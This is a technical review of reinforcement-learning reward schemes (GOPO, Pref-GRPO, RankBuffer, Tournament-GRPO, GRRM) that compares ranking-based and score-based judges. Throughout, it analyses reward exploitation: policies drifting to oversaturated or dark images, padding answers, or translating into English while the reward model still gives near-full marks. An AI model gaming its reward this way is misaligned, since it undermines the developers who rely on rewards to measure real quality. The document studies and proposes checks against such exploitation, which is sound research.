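A method that trains faster looks better after an equal number of steps, even if both methods eventually reach the same quality. To separate speed from quality, we can compare policies with equal proxy rewards. Choi and colleagues did this by having GPT-5 compare the final GRPO policy with the GOPO checkpoint that had the same validation score.

| Model and task | Average win rate at equal steps | Step where GOPO matches GRPO's final score | Win rate there, against final GRPO | Win rate of final GOPO, against final GRPO |
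|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, summaries | 0.57 | 100 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| 8B, chat | 0.53 | 125 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| 4B, summaries | 0.53 | 125 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| 4B, chat | 0.53 | 175 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 1.7B, summaries | 0.55 | 250 | 0.52 | 0.58 |

All win rates in the table are for a sampling temperature of 0.5. If ranks gave a better trade-off between proxy reward and quality, GOPO should win clearly when the proxy rewards are equal. Its win rate in that case averages about 0.52, and with 500 comparisons, chance would often produce a result that far from 0.50. The simplest interpretation is that GOPO raises the proxy reward faster than GRPO but has about the same quality at a given proxy reward. A small real improvement in the trade-off would also fit, because the lead to be explained is only about 4 points.

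The last two columns both compare GOPO with the final GRPO policy. GOPO's average win rate rose from about 0.52 at the matching checkpoint to 0.55 at the end of training. Quality apparently still improved as the proxy reward increased, so these runs may have ended before serious exploitation began. That would make GOPO's effect on exploitation hard to see.

Summarization with the 4-billion-parameter model is a possible exception. Averaged over three temperatures, GOPO's win rate fell from 0.56 at the first four checkpoints to 0.50 at the last three. The judge no longer preferred its summaries, even though its proxy reward was still higher than GRPO's at the end. The drop could be the start of the familiar divergence between proxy reward and summary quality, or just variation between checkpoints.

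These comparisons can also fail to detect a decline shared by both policies. GPT-5 judged each GOPO policy against a GRPO policy trained on the same reward model. If both learned to pad their answers equally, both would get worse but the win rate would stay at 0.50. A comparison with the starting model, like the one Fu and colleagues used for the sigmoid, would reveal the decline.

The instruction-following task has a more independent measure. A program checks whether responses to the IFEval benchmark obey explicit constraints, such as a length limit or a ban on commas, though a response can obey them and still be a poor answer. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model, GOPO's best checkpoint scored higher than GRPO's and came earlier in training. Faster learning alone explains this result least well, unless GRPO was still improving when training stopped.

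Choi and colleagues also compare some responses side by side. In one example, GRPO's summaries describe a dieter as having avoided caffeine, although the dieter wrote in the original post that they hadn't given up coffee. GOPO's summaries avoid this error. In another example, GOPO's feature article on art therapy includes the line that chronic pain "can make the world feel smaller", while GRPO's lists benefits in general terms. This difference is harder to assess than the gain in accuracy, because more vivid prose may suit a feature article but may also be what a reward model overrates.

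### Larger updates as a rival explanation

GOPO changes the size of the advantages along with their spacing. GRPO's advantages have an average square of exactly 1 because of the division by the standard deviation. For GOPO the average square is

4(G + 1) / (3(G − 1)),

which is about 1.71 for groups of eight. Choi and colleagues prove that, if the responses' contributions to the gradient are uncorrelated and equally noisy, the expected squared size of the gradient's random part is proportional to this average. The ratio is largest for small groups. It falls to 1.38 for groups of 64 and never goes below 4/3.

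The problem is clearest in groups of two, where GRPO gives the better response an advantage of 1 and the worse one −1, while GOPO gives them 2 and −2. At this group size, GOPO is GRPO with doubled advantages, so any difference between the two methods comes from the doubling.

With eight responses, GOPO's advantages have a variance of 1.71, so they equal standardized ranks multiplied by 1.31. With plain gradient steps, this factor acts like a 31% higher learning rate. An Adam-style optimizer would cancel much of it, but the KL penalty doesn't grow with the advantages, so it would still carry about 24% less weight relative to the reward. Either way, the policy can move further from the starting model.

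Choi and colleagues report that KL divergence grew more steeply under GOPO, which they attribute to its larger gradients. They measured the KL divergence of the smallest GOPO model after 500 steps, then stopped training the larger models when their GOPO policies reached the same value. This makes the runs comparable across model sizes, but comparing GOPO with GRPO at equal steps is still uneven because the GOPO policy has moved farther.

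The spacing of GOPO's advantages also matters, because it shrinks the advantage of extreme outliers but strengthens the training signal almost everywhere else. If eight scores follow a normal distribution, GRPO gives the top response an advantage of about 1.58 on average, while GOPO always gives it 2. If a lone exploit scores far above seven near-equal responses, its advantage approaches 2.65 under GRPO but is still 2 under GOPO. Standardized ranks without the factor of 1.31 would give the top response 1.53 in both cases.

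Choi and colleagues also argue for using ranks in large groups. They prove that GOPO's gradients stay within a fixed bound as the group size G grows, while their bound for GRPO, which assumes that the scores have light tails, rises in proportion to √(log G). This increase is very slow, and their experiments used only groups of eight.

Dividing GOPO's advantages by 1.31 would remove the difference in scale without extra compute. If GOPO still reached a given proxy reward sooner, the even spacing would be the reason. Testing whether the even spacing limits exploitation would also require plotting judged quality against KL divergence for both methods, preferably in runs long enough for GRPO's quality to fall.

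### Pref-GRPO on image generation

In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev, an open image generator, using GRPO with eight images per prompt, and the reward exploitation was visible in the images. When the reward was HPS, a model that predicts human preferences between images, the colors became oversaturated. Image quality began to decline at around step 160 while the HPS score kept rising. When the reward model was UnifiedReward, the images drifted toward an unnaturally dark style.

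Their remedy is to train on win rates from a pairwise judge, UnifiedReward-Think. They also tried an intermediate version that better isolates the effect of the transform. It keeps the ordinary UnifiedReward scores but converts them into win rates by checking which image in each pair scores higher.

Wang and colleagues built UniGenBench, a set of 600 prompts, to evaluate the policies. The language model Gemini 2.5 Pro checks each image against one to five requirements from its prompt. Wang and colleagues also used GenEval, which tests whether images contain the right objects, and several learned measures of image quality.

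| Training reward | UniGenBench | GenEval | UnifiedReward score | PickScore | ImageReward | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 61.30 | 62.92 | 3.04 | 22.42 | 1.27 | 6.13 |
| HPS | 58.77 | 59.31 | 3.09 | 22.62 | 1.34 | 6.20 |
| HPS and CLIP | 61.81 | 64.85 | 3.08 | 22.61 | 1.30 | 6.25 |
| UnifiedReward, raw scores | 63.62 | 67.28 | 3.14 | 22.88 | 1.38 | 6.31 |
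| UnifiedReward, same scores as win rates | 64.32 | 68.13 | 3.20 | 22.91 | 1.39 | 6.35 |
| Pairwise judge, win rates | 69.46 | 70.53 | 3.26 | 23.02 | 1.44 | 6.52 |

Training with the full method gives a UniGenBench score of 69.5, compared with 63.6 for training on raw UnifiedReward scores. The largest gains are in rendering text, from 34.4 to 47.1, and in prompts that require logical reasoning, from 32.1 to 44.1. Converting the UnifiedReward scores into win rates accounts for 0.7 points of the overall gain of 5.8. The other 5.1 points came with the new judge. Unlike UnifiedReward, that judge sees two images at once, and its developers also trained it to reason step by step.

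In the HPS run, all four learned quality scores went up even though the policy got worse at following prompts, losing 2.5 points on UniGenBench and 3.6 on GenEval. The four scoring models apparently share some of HPS's bias toward saturated color, which is a reason to treat their scores with caution. When Wang and colleagues added CLIP, which measures how well an image matches its text, to the reward, the policy recovered the lost points on both benchmarks. They report that this reduced the oversaturation but did not remove it.

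### The dark images

The ablation with the same scores comes closer than any other experiment in either paper to directly testing whether changing reward values limits exploitation. Wang and colleagues report that the change noticeably reduced the dark style, but they show this only in sample pictures and report no brightness measurements.

None of the numbers in the table can substitute for a measurement of the drift toward darker images. Training on raw UnifiedReward scores made the images darker, yet it improved every measure in the table over the starting model, including both benchmarks. An image of a glass cat with butterfly wings can include all of those elements and still be much too dark. The small improvements from switching to win rates therefore provide little evidence about whether the drift slowed.

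Those improvements may not be reliable either. Two nearly identical versions of Pref-GRPO, which used 25 and 30 image-generation steps during training, give a rough idea of how much the scores vary. They differed by 0.04 on UnifiedReward, 0.05 on PickScore, 0.02 on ImageReward and 0.04 on the aesthetic score. Switching to win rates changed the same four scores by similar amounts (0.06, 0.03, 0.01 and 0.04). The gains of 0.7 on UniGenBench and 0.85 on GenEval look more reliable, because those scores barely differed between 25 and 30 steps. Each result still appears to come from a single training run.

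The policy trained on win rates ended with a higher UnifiedReward score than the one trained on the scores themselves, 3.20 against 3.14. If the pictures are representative, its images were also less dark, so it must have raised the score partly by some means other than darkening them. The transform would then have changed the direction of training as well as the speed, which is a more interesting result than that of *GOPO*. Plotting average brightness, which is easy to compute, against the UnifiedReward score for both runs would show whether this happened.

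### Testing the "illusory advantage"

Wang and colleagues attribute the exploitation to what they call an illusory advantage. Reward models tend to give similar images nearly identical scores, so the group's standard deviation is tiny. Dividing by it turns trivial differences into large advantages, which the policy then learns to optimize. They support this with a formula in which the gradient's size is inversely proportional to the standard deviation.

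The formula holds only if the differences between scores stay fixed while the standard deviation shrinks, but the standard deviation is small because those differences are small. After dividing by the standard deviation, the average squared advantage is 1 whether the scores are a thousandth of a point apart or ten points apart. *Pref-GRPO* also divides the win rates by their own standard deviation, which cancels their greater variance in the same way. *Bridging Spherical Black-Box Optimizers* (2026) treats ranking and standardization as alternative ways to control the size of updates.

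The example that Wang and colleagues use to illustrate the problem shows how little changes. HPS gave four images scores between 0.3457 and 0.3530.

| Image | HPS score | Advantage from score | Pairwise win rate | Advantage from win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3457 | −1.44 | 0.00 | −1.34 |
| 2 | 0.3530 | 1.39 | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| 3 | 0.3496 | 0.07 | 1.00 | 1.34 |
| 4 | 0.3494 | −0.01 | 0.33 | −0.46 |

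Switching from HPS to the pairwise judge increases the standard deviation of the rewards about 140 times, from 0.0026 to 0.37, but reduces the gap between the highest and lowest advantages by 5%, from 2.83 to 2.68. The winner also changes, because HPS gives the highest score to image 2 and the pairwise judge gives it to image 3. This change comes from a difference between the scorers and has nothing to do with amplification.

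Computing win rates from the HPS scores instead would amplify the smallest difference even more. The scores of images 3 and 4 differ by 0.0002. Their advantages differ by 0.08 when computed from the raw scores, and would differ by 0.89 when computed from win rates.

A constant of 0.0001 in GRPO's denominator would shrink raw-score advantages in this group by about 4% but hardly change win-rate advantages. The larger variance of win rates therefore leads, if anything, to slightly larger updates, so the argument still fails when the constant is included.

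Wang and colleagues also observe that HPS led to exploitation sooner than UnifiedReward, and suggest that this is because HPS's score differences are smaller. But dividing by the group's standard deviation removes this difference between the two reward models as well. HPS may instead have a stronger or more easily exploited bias.

The paper considers keeping the raw scores and shrinking or clipping the advantages instead. It argues that this would only make the updates smaller, and that training would still push the policy toward unreliable increases in the score. An earlier version adds that smaller advantages slow learning, and that a larger divisor makes the policy less responsive to real differences in quality.

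The reply is reasonable, but it weakens the original explanation. If oversized advantages were the root cause, shrinking them should help. The reply also points to a deeper fault, the pursuit of unreliable score increases, and this remains when the win rates are computed from the same scores. An image that gains a thousandth of a point by being darker still beats any image that would otherwise have led it by less than that. A pairwise judge could remove the fault by preferring the brighter image, but the improvement would then come from better judgments rather than from the use of win rates.

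### Outliers and ties

If win rates from the same scores do reduce the drift, outliers may be a better explanation. *Efficient Natural Evolution Strategies* (2012) recommends ranks because extreme scores distort the gradient, and reports that rank-based rewards worked best across various problems. Ranks limit how much a single dark image with an unusually high score can affect the update, as they do for any isolated exploit of the reward. This would slow the spread of dark images early in training, when they are still rare.

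Outliers can also be low. In a group of eight, one badly broken image can lower the mean and inflate the standard deviation so much that the other seven get nearly the same positive advantage. The update then mainly teaches the policy to avoid broken images. With ranks, the best of the seven gets a large positive advantage and the worst of them gets a negative one. This might explain the small gains on the benchmarks, if broken images are common.

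Neither effect would stop the drift permanently. Once all eight images are dark, darkness no longer makes any of them an outlier. If UnifiedReward still scores the darkest one highest, ranking gives that image the full reward, so we would expect the images to darken more slowly at first but to keep darkening later.

Ties are a less promising explanation. The *Pref-GRPO* formula gives an image a point only for a win, so neither image gets a point from a tie. Suppose one image in a group of eight scores 3.3, six score 3.2 and one scores 3.1. With raw scores, the top image has an advantage of 2.00 and the six in the middle have 0. With the win-only formula, the top image gets seven points, the middle six get one each, and the bottom one gets none.

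| Training value | Top image | Six middle images | Bottom image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 2.00 | 0.00 | −2.00 |
| Win rate, no points for a tie | 2.61 | −0.30 | −0.79 |
| Win rate, half a point for a tie | 2.00 | 0.00 | −2.00 |

The rule in the formula strengthens the push toward a lone winner, which would speed up the spread of an exploit. Giving half a point for each tie restores the raw-score advantages in this example. Ties could help only if the comparison treated very close scores as equal, so that training ignored meaninglessly small differences. That would address the problem Wang and colleagues describe, but exact ranks and strict score comparisons don't treat close scores as equal.

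The two papers also disagree about whether small score differences are worth keeping, although both train on rewards that depend only on comparisons. Wang and colleagues see amplifying these differences as the cause of exploitation. Choi and colleagues present it as an advantage of GOPO, arguing that the reward model's ranking is reliable even when the gaps are small.

A shuffled control could test which view is right. A team could train on ranks as usual but randomly order responses whose scores differ by less than some threshold. If the shuffled run reached the same quality, the small differences contained no useful information. If the policy also exploited the reward model less, they contained a bias that ranking had been amplifying. *From Absolute to Relative* (2026) includes a related control for mathematics, which randomly ordered the correct answers among themselves and the incorrect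 answers among themselves. This control produced 1.2 points of the method's 1.7-point gain over GRPO.

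## Comparisons of judges that rank group members with judges that score them singly

In *Pref-GRPO*, most of the improvement came with a new judge, and little came from turning the old scores into win rates. Several other teams have built judges that read a group's responses together and rank them, and report better policies than with judges that score each response alone. These gains would support comparison itself only if they came from a more accurate order. They could also come from evenly spaced rewards, which ranking would produce from any judge's scores, or from a judge that is stronger or has more information.

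### From comparisons to rewards

A group of eight responses contains 28 pairs, so computing win rates with a pairwise judge takes 28 calls per prompt.

A knockout tournament for eight responses needs only seven calls, because each match eliminates one response. *Tournament-GRPO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a response one point for each match it wins, repeats the tournament with new random pairings, and rescales the totals to between 0 and 1. In a single tournament, the champion gets 3 points, the losing finalist 2, the losing semifinalists 1 each, and the other four responses 0. After GRPO's normalization, the champion's advantage is 2.02, compared with 1.53 for the top response under ordinary ranks. Scores also depend on the draw, because the second-best response meets the best one in the first round one time in seven, and then earns no more than the worst response. Repeating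 the tournament averages out some of this luck. In another version, the judge reads four responses at a time and advances two, which takes three calls per tournament.

ArenaRL (Zhang et al., 2026) first compares one response in the group with each of the others, then uses the results to seed a knockout bracket. *RankBuffer* (2026), which tests its own version of ArenaRL, reports 14 matches for a group of eight. The judge sees each match in both display orders, which makes 28 calls.

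A judge can also read the whole group and return a ranking in one call. The Ranking Reward Model in *From Absolute to Relative* does this for four responses at a time. The method splits a group of eight into two sets of four, so the model never directly compares 16 of the 28 pairs.

For each prompt, *RankBuffer* keeps a list of earlier responses ordered from worst to best, and the judge decides where each new response belongs on the list. If several new responses land between the same two stored ones, the judge ranks them against each other in another call. The method then gives the eight new responses evenly spaced rewards from −1 to 1. It also adds some of them to the list and drops stored responses that new ones no longer land next to.

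| Method | Judge calls for eight responses |
|---|---|
| Scoring each response alone | 8 |
| All pairs, one display order | 28 |
| All pairs, both display orders | 56 |
| Knockout tournament, run once | 7 |
| Knockout tournament, run three times | 21 |
| ArenaRL | 28 |
| One ranking of the whole group | 1 |
| RankBuffer | About 9 |

The number of calls is not a reliable measure of computing used, because a call with several long responses takes more computing than a call with one. RankBuffer made 17% more calls than single scoring in its main experiment but used 3.5 times as many tokens. In *Tournament-GRPO*, training took about 11 hours with single scores and 60 hours with one tournament per prompt, although the tournament needs one fewer call. Each further tournament added only three to five hours, so most of the difference must come from something other than the number of calls, perhaps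 longer responses.

A ranking model can also use less compute than a scoring model. *From Absolute to Relative* estimates that 100 training steps take 79 GPU-hours with its ranking model and 86 with a scoring model that reads responses one by one.

### Order effects

Judges often favor a response because of where it appears in the prompt. Suppose response A is better than response B by one point on the Bradley–Terry scale, and the judge adds one point to whichever response comes first. A then wins 88% of the time when it comes first and 50% when it comes second.

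RankBuffer's versions of the tournament and pairwise methods choose the display order at random, which turns this bias into noise. A then wins 69% of the time on average, slightly less than the 73% it would win without the bias. Judging both orders and averaging the verdicts gives the same average with less noise, but takes twice as many judge calls.

A stricter rule keeps a verdict only if the judge picks the same response in both orders. In this example, if the two verdicts are independent, they conflict half the time. A wins 88% of the remaining comparisons, so the verdicts become more reliable, but half of the pairs give the policy no training signal. *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation* (Cao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) trains small models to play characters by splitting each group into random pairs and applying this rule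 to each pair.

Swapping is less practical for a judge that ranks eight responses at once, because eight responses have 40,320 possible display orders. RankBuffer's placement step always lists the stored responses from worst to best, so a judge biased toward the middle of the list would put many responses in the same interval, though the second call can still separate them.

Swapping the order of the answers corrects only for position bias. A judge biased toward long answers will favor a padded answer in both orders and so pass the consistency check.

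### Is the order more accurate?

The clearest evidence that judges rank better when they see responses together comes from translation. In *GRRM*, Yang and colleagues had the same language models score translations one at a time and in groups of two to four, then counted how many pairs they ordered correctly. Most of the tests used human quality ratings to determine the correct order. A harder test paired an expert's translation with a weaker model's, on sentences full of idioms, slang and technical terms.

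| Judge | Average accuracy | Accuracy on hard pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 40.0% | 44.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, one at a time | 56.2% | 51.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, together | 70.1% | 88.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1, one at a time | 51.7% | 47.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1, together | 67.7% | 81.8% |

In one example, a Chinese restaurant offer literally reads "seven-five discount", meaning that customers pay 75% of the price. One translation reads "75% off" and the other "25% off". DeepSeek-R1 gave both translations 10 out of 10 when it scored them separately. When given both together, it detected that the numbers conflicted and gave the incorrect "75% off" a score of 1.

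Part of the gain comes from breaking ties. The accuracy measure counts a tie as an error unless the human ratings also tie. Gemini gave the top mark to 28–64% of translations, depending on the dataset, when it scored them one at a time, and to 22–40% when it scored them together.

Yang and colleagues also trained three reward models from the same 7-billion-parameter language model. One, which writes out its reasoning and scores each translation alone, had an average accuracy of 48.6%. An ordinary Bradley–Terry model reached 62.1%, and their own model, GRRM, which reasons about the whole group before scoring it, reached 64.4%. The first model and GRRM learned from different labels, so the large gap between them doesn't isolate the effect of comparison. Gemini produced the first model's labels by scoring translations alone, which is less accurate than judging them as a group. The Bradley–Terry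 model learned from Gemini's group judgments, as GRRM did, and trailed GRRM by about two points on average but by 15 points on the hard pairs (59% to 74%). Reading the translations together, or reasoning about them, seems to matter most when the error is hard to see.

Two existing translation metrics help separate these explanations because they take a second translation as input but produce no written reasoning. They ranked about 66% of the hard pairs correctly, between the accuracies of the Bradley–Terry model and GRRM. Their training also differed in other ways, so this is only a rough indication that comparison and reasoning both contribute.

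Consistency is separate from accuracy. *Prioritizing the Best* (Jia, Zhang and Jiang, 2026) studied models that answer questions about images. A program checks each final answer, and a judge assesses the reasoning, because a model can reach the right answer through reasoning that contradicts it. The judge assessed the same eight responses to each of 500 prompts four times. The variance of a response's reward across the four assessments averaged 0.026 when the judge scored responses alone and 0.016 when it ranked them together.

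That 38% reduction may overstate the benefit. The ranking covers only responses with correct answers, and every other response always gets a ranking reward of zero. If the average includes those zeros, and they make up more than 38% of the responses, the rewards of the ranked responses varied more than the single scores. The comparison should also account for how far apart each judge scores good and bad responses, because a judge that gave every response the same score would have no variance.

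### Training on rankings

*RankBuffer* has the broadest comparison of training methods. It trained Qwen3-8B on 1,000 open-ended prompts for 200 steps, with eight responses per prompt. The judge was always Qwen3-30B-A3B, with the same list of criteria for each prompt. It either scored responses from 0 to 10 or compared them in one of several ways. The table's average covers AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard v2, WildBench v2 and WritingBench.

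| Training reward | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard | Average of four | Judge calls | Judge tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 31.1 | 9.3 | 35.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Single scores, GRPO | 72.7 | 27.5 | 53.1 | 31,000 | 25 million |
| Single scores, Dr. GRPO | 56.2 | 18.9 | 45.6 | 32,000 | 22 million |
| RankBuffer | 82.8 | 30.2 | 57.3 | 37,000 | 89 million |
| Three tournaments | 80.8 | 29.5 | 56.8 | 84,000 | 157 million |
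| ArenaRL | 82.2 | 30.3 | 57.5 | 101,000 | 155 million |
| All pairs, ranked by win rate | 81.8 | 27.0 | 56.4 | 103,000 | 188 million |
| All pairs, rewarded by wins | 82.9 | 29.8 | 57.7 | 104,000 | 201 million |

RankBuffer beats GRPO on single scores by 10 points on AlpacaEval and by about 2 to 3 points on each of the other benchmarks. It does about as well as the other ranking methods with roughly half their tokens or a little more. The methods in the last two rows both compare all the pairs with the same judge and differ mainly in how they handle ties, yet their averages are 1.3 points apart, which gives an idea of the noise. So the small differences among the ranking methods mean little, but the gap of about 4 points between RankBuffer and single scores looks real.

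Comparing responses didn't always help. In another run, the judge compared each response with seven fixed responses from the Nectar dataset, and the reward was based on its wins. This run averaged 51.6, lower than with single scores, despite using seven times as many calls. This is probably because the policy became better than the fixed responses, and GRPO learns nothing from a group that wins every comparison. RankBuffer avoids this by adding better responses to its list as the policy improves, and by ranking responses that land in the same place. By the end of training, most responses at the top of the list were the policy's own.

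A drawback of this updating is that when the policy learns a style the judge overrates, responses in that style move to the top of the list and become the standard for later ones.

*Tournament-GRPO* trains Qwen2.5-7B to search the web and write research reports, which Qwen2.5-72B judges. After 600 steps, the policy trained on comparisons of all pairs scored 46.3 on Deep Research Bench. Training with knockout tournaments gave scores of 42.4 with one repeat, 51.0 with two, 52.3 with three and 46.3 with four. By step 1,100, the run with three repeats had fallen to 47.8, while the run with four had risen to 55.0.

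More repeats should make the rewards less noisy, so the scores have no obvious reason to rise and fall like this. Each setting had one training run, and the swings suggest that luck in training can move the score by several points. It is also unclear why a tournament would beat a comparison of all pairs, which contains more information about the order. The tournament may have scored higher because of its extra push toward the champion, or by chance.

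### Separating the causes

The best way to test evenly spaced rewards is to use the same judge and change only how the rewards are assigned. *From Absolute to Relative* did this for open-ended writing, with a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy and two existing reward models, Skywork and URM. The table shows the resulting scores on WritingBench.

| Training reward | WritingBench score |
|---|---|
| None (after fine-tuning) | 70.9 |
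| Skywork, raw scores | 72.9 |
| Skywork, same scores as ranks | 73.6 |
| URM, raw scores | 73.1 |
| URM, same scores as ranks | 74.7 |
| Ranking Reward Model | 81.3 |

Ranking the same scores added 0.8 points with one reward model and 1.6 with the other. Switching to the new ranking model added at least 6.6 more. The new model takes four responses as input together, but its training data also differed. Its developers trained it on ranked responses from models of various sizes and used a stronger language model to settle some of the rankings. The larger gain could therefore come from comparing responses, from better training data, or from both.

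On mathematics, ordering equally correct answers at random preserved most of the gain, so the learned order added only half a point.

Jia and colleagues also held the judge fixed, but they converted the same kind of ranking into rewards with four formulas. Some spaced the rewards evenly, and others gave most of the reward to the top response. Their main measure, the share of answers that are correct and also follow from the reasoning, ranged only from 53.2% to 54.7% across the formulas, compared with 52.3% when the same judge scored each response alone. This suggests that the spacing matters less than whether the judge reads the responses together or alone.

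But ranking and single scoring also differ in how they treat wrong answers, which may account for some of the 2.4-point gain. The training formula adds the single score to the reward whether or not the final answer is correct, so a wrong answer with tidy reasoning can earn a substantial reward. The ranking only redistributes reward among correct answers. A simple control would settle the question by having the judge score only the correct answers, one at a time, and centering those scores within the group.

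One of RankBuffer's ablations shows that evenly spaced rewards aren't enough. It hid the text of the stored responses and left only their labels, so the judge had to place new responses without seeing the ones the labels stood for. The rewards were still evenly spaced, but the AlpacaEval score fell from 82.8 to 51.9, well below the 72.7 from single scores. Another ablation kept the text but skipped the second call, so responses in the same interval tied. The average over the four benchmarks fell from 57.3 to 54.3, which is closer to the average for single scores than to that for full RankBuffer. Separating close responses therefore seems to produce most of the benefit.

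Some of RankBuffer's gain could also come from the information its judge has about good answers, since its first stored responses came from Nectar rather than from the policy. The developers tested this by starting the list with the policy's own responses. The average was 55.3 when they kept updating the list and 56.5 when they froze it after the first pass through the data. Both are above 53.4, the best result from a method that used single scores. Outside examples therefore aren't necessary to outperform those methods, though they may help.

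No run in *RankBuffer* converts the judge's single scores to ranks. Such a run would show how much of the gain comes from the spacing of the rewards when the judge and the policy are the same. It would be useful because the GRPO and Dr. GRPO runs on single scores have averages 7.5 points apart, even though they differ mainly in whether the algorithm divides by the group's standard deviation. The way a method scales its rewards can matter more than whether the judge compares responses.

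*Tournament-GRPO* reports a similar result. One of its baselines, GDPO, scores each response alone on several criteria and normalizes the scores for each criterion separately before adding them up. By step 1,100 it had reached 50.7, about the same as the 50.6 from comparing all pairs. A judge that scores responses singly can apparently do as well as one that compares them if no single criterion dominates the total.

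Even spacing plays a small role in these tests. Seeing responses side by side probably helps the judge, most clearly when single scores would tie or when an error is hard to notice in a response read alone. The largest gains, such as the Ranking Reward Model's, come from changes that also introduce a new judge.

### Shared judges and long runs

Qwen3-30B-A3B provided the training rewards for RankBuffer and also graded all four benchmarks, so the benchmark scores can't rule out exploitation of that judge. The comparison with single scores has the same problem, because a method that exploits the judge more efficiently would also score higher. The checkpoints already exist, so grading them again with an unrelated judge would be an easy check.

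Other studies have less overlap, but few of them follow quality over a long run.

| Work | Judge in training | Measure of quality | Followed during training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *RankBuffer* | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Same model | Final scores |
| *Tournament-GRPO* | Qwen2.5-72B | Same model, plus Qwen3-30B-A3B at step 600 | With the training judge only |
| *GRRM* | Trained ranking model | DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss-120b and translation metrics | Final scores |
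| *From Absolute to Relative*, writing | Trained ranking model | WritingBench's own critic model | Final scores |
| *Prioritizing the Best* | gpt-oss-20b | Checked answers and a consistency judge | Yes, for about 140 steps |

The second judge's grades in *Tournament-GRPO* support the main result. It graded policies from step 600, including tournaments in which the judge read four responses at a time.

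| Training reward | Training judge, step 600 | Second judge, step 600 | Training judge, step 1,100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 32.1 | 14.1 | |
| One overall score | 38.6 | 30.5 | 32.1 |
| One score per criterion | 42.8 | 24.2 | 41.2 |
| All pairs | 46.3 | 35.5 | 50.6 |
| Two tournaments | 50.0 | 42.0 | 53.6 |
| Three tournaments | 42.6 | 38.7 | 46.0 |

The second judge also put every tournament policy above every baseline, so the advantage isn't specific to the training judge. But among the policies trained on single scores, the one with a score per criterion came first under the training judge and last under the second. That policy may have learned something that mainly the training judge rewards. Both judges are Qwen models, however, and may share some biases.

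The policy trained on one overall score also fell back to its starting level by step 1,100, even when graded by the judge used in training. The benchmark uses a different prompt for that judge than training did, so the policy could have learned to score well on the training prompt without improving on the benchmark. The policy trained by comparing all pairs showed no such decline. But the second judge did not grade later checkpoints, where exploitation of a comparing judge would be most likely to show.

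Jia and colleagues track quality more closely. When they rewarded only a correct final answer, the share of answers that were both correct and consistent peaked at about 51% after 20 to 30 steps and fell to 47% by step 140. When they added a reward from a judge that ranked the answers, the share kept rising. With a judge that scored answers singly, the share also ended higher than it did without a judge. These results are encouraging for ranking, but the reward always included a check of the final answer, which leaves less room for exploitation than in open-ended writing.

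*GRRM* reports the most striking failure of single scores. The researchers trained its reward models only on Chinese and English translations, then used them to train policies on ten languages. The table gives gpt-oss-120b's grades for translation from English into seven other languages.

| Training reward | Policy that reasons first | Policy that translates directly |
|---|---|---|
| None (after fine-tuning) | 65.7 | 75.3 |
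| Single scores with reasoning | 8.2 | 7.1 |
| Bradley–Terry model | 64.9 | 78.2 |
| GRRM | 83.9 | 78.9 |
| BLEURT, a metric that uses human translations | 82.0 | 77.5 |

The policies trained on single scores with reasoning often answered in English whatever language the prompt asked for, and the reward model still gave these answers nearly full marks. Training with GRRM avoided this. A translation in the wrong language is easy to spot next to one in the right language, so comparing them can stop the behavior while it is still rare. If all four translations were in English, the comparison would not reveal the error. Yang and colleagues acknowledge the weakness that a ranking gives a high reward to the best response in a bad group.

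BLEURT scores each translation without seeing the others in the group, and it worked nearly as well as GRRM. The Bradley–Terry model did too when the policy translated directly. So scoring each translation separately isn't enough to cause the failure. The scoring model that failed had a serious weakness, and comparing translations was one of several ways to avoid it.

Yang and colleagues also used GRRM to pick the best of four translations from a policy already trained with it. On Chinese and English, this raised the average grade from 87.6 to 88.3. Before that training, it had raised the grade from 77.4 to 82.5. GRRM still tended to pick better translations after the training, which would be unlikely if the policy had learned mainly to exploit its preferences. The gain was much smaller partly because the four translations had become more alike in quality.

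### Length corrections

If comparison removed a judge's bias toward long answers, developers wouldn't need to correct for length separately. Some of them do. Cao and colleagues multiply each winner's reward by

(length of the shortest winner in the group) / (length of this winner),

so a winner that is twice as long as the shortest one earns half as much. Losers get a fixed penalty. The researchers say that they added this rule to reduce the judge's bias toward long responses.

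The rule weakens the incentive to pad but doesn't reverse it. Each pair has one winner and one loser. If a loser gets −1 and the winners' average reward is m, the group average is (m − 1)/2, which is at most zero because m can't exceed 1. A winner's reward is always above zero, however long the response is, so its advantage is positive unless another part of the reward offsets this. Training therefore still makes a response more likely when it wins only because of its padding.

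*From Absolute to Relative* uses a stronger length correction on tasks with checkable answers. It sorts correct answers by length in steps of 2,048 tokens and uses the ranking model only to order answers within each step. A much shorter correct answer therefore always beats a longer one, regardless of the model's ranking. Without the correction, answers were 5% longer and average accuracy was practically the same (47.2% instead of 47.1%). This rule works because a program can confirm that the short answer is correct, whereas in open-ended writing the shorter response may leave something out.

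One of Cao and colleagues' comparisons also overstates the benefit of pairwise rewards. When they replaced their pairwise reward with a scalar one, the score for staying in character fell from 4.99 to 4.22. But their method includes a bonus for varied responses, which dominated training without the pairwise reward, and responses became more than three times as varied. In a fairer comparison, with no bonus in either run, the scores were 4.97 with pairwise rewards and 4.88 with ordinary GRPO.

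On that 3-billion-parameter model, a separate score for general answer quality fell from 3.11 before training to 2.51 with GRPO and to 2.81 with pairwise rewards and no bonus for variety.

### Several preference dimensions and use in production

A ranking still puts all the responses on one line. General Preference Reinforcement Learning replaces the single score with several preference dimensions. Two dimensions are enough to show what this adds. Give each response a pair of numbers (a, b), and let the chance that response 1 beats response 2 be

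σ(a₁b₂ − a₂b₁).

If b is 1 for every response, this is the Bradley–Terry formula with a as the score. But three responses spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1 each beat the next one 70% of the time, a cycle that no single score can produce. Extra dimensions therefore let a model reproduce a judge's preferences more faithfully, including any bias toward padded responses.

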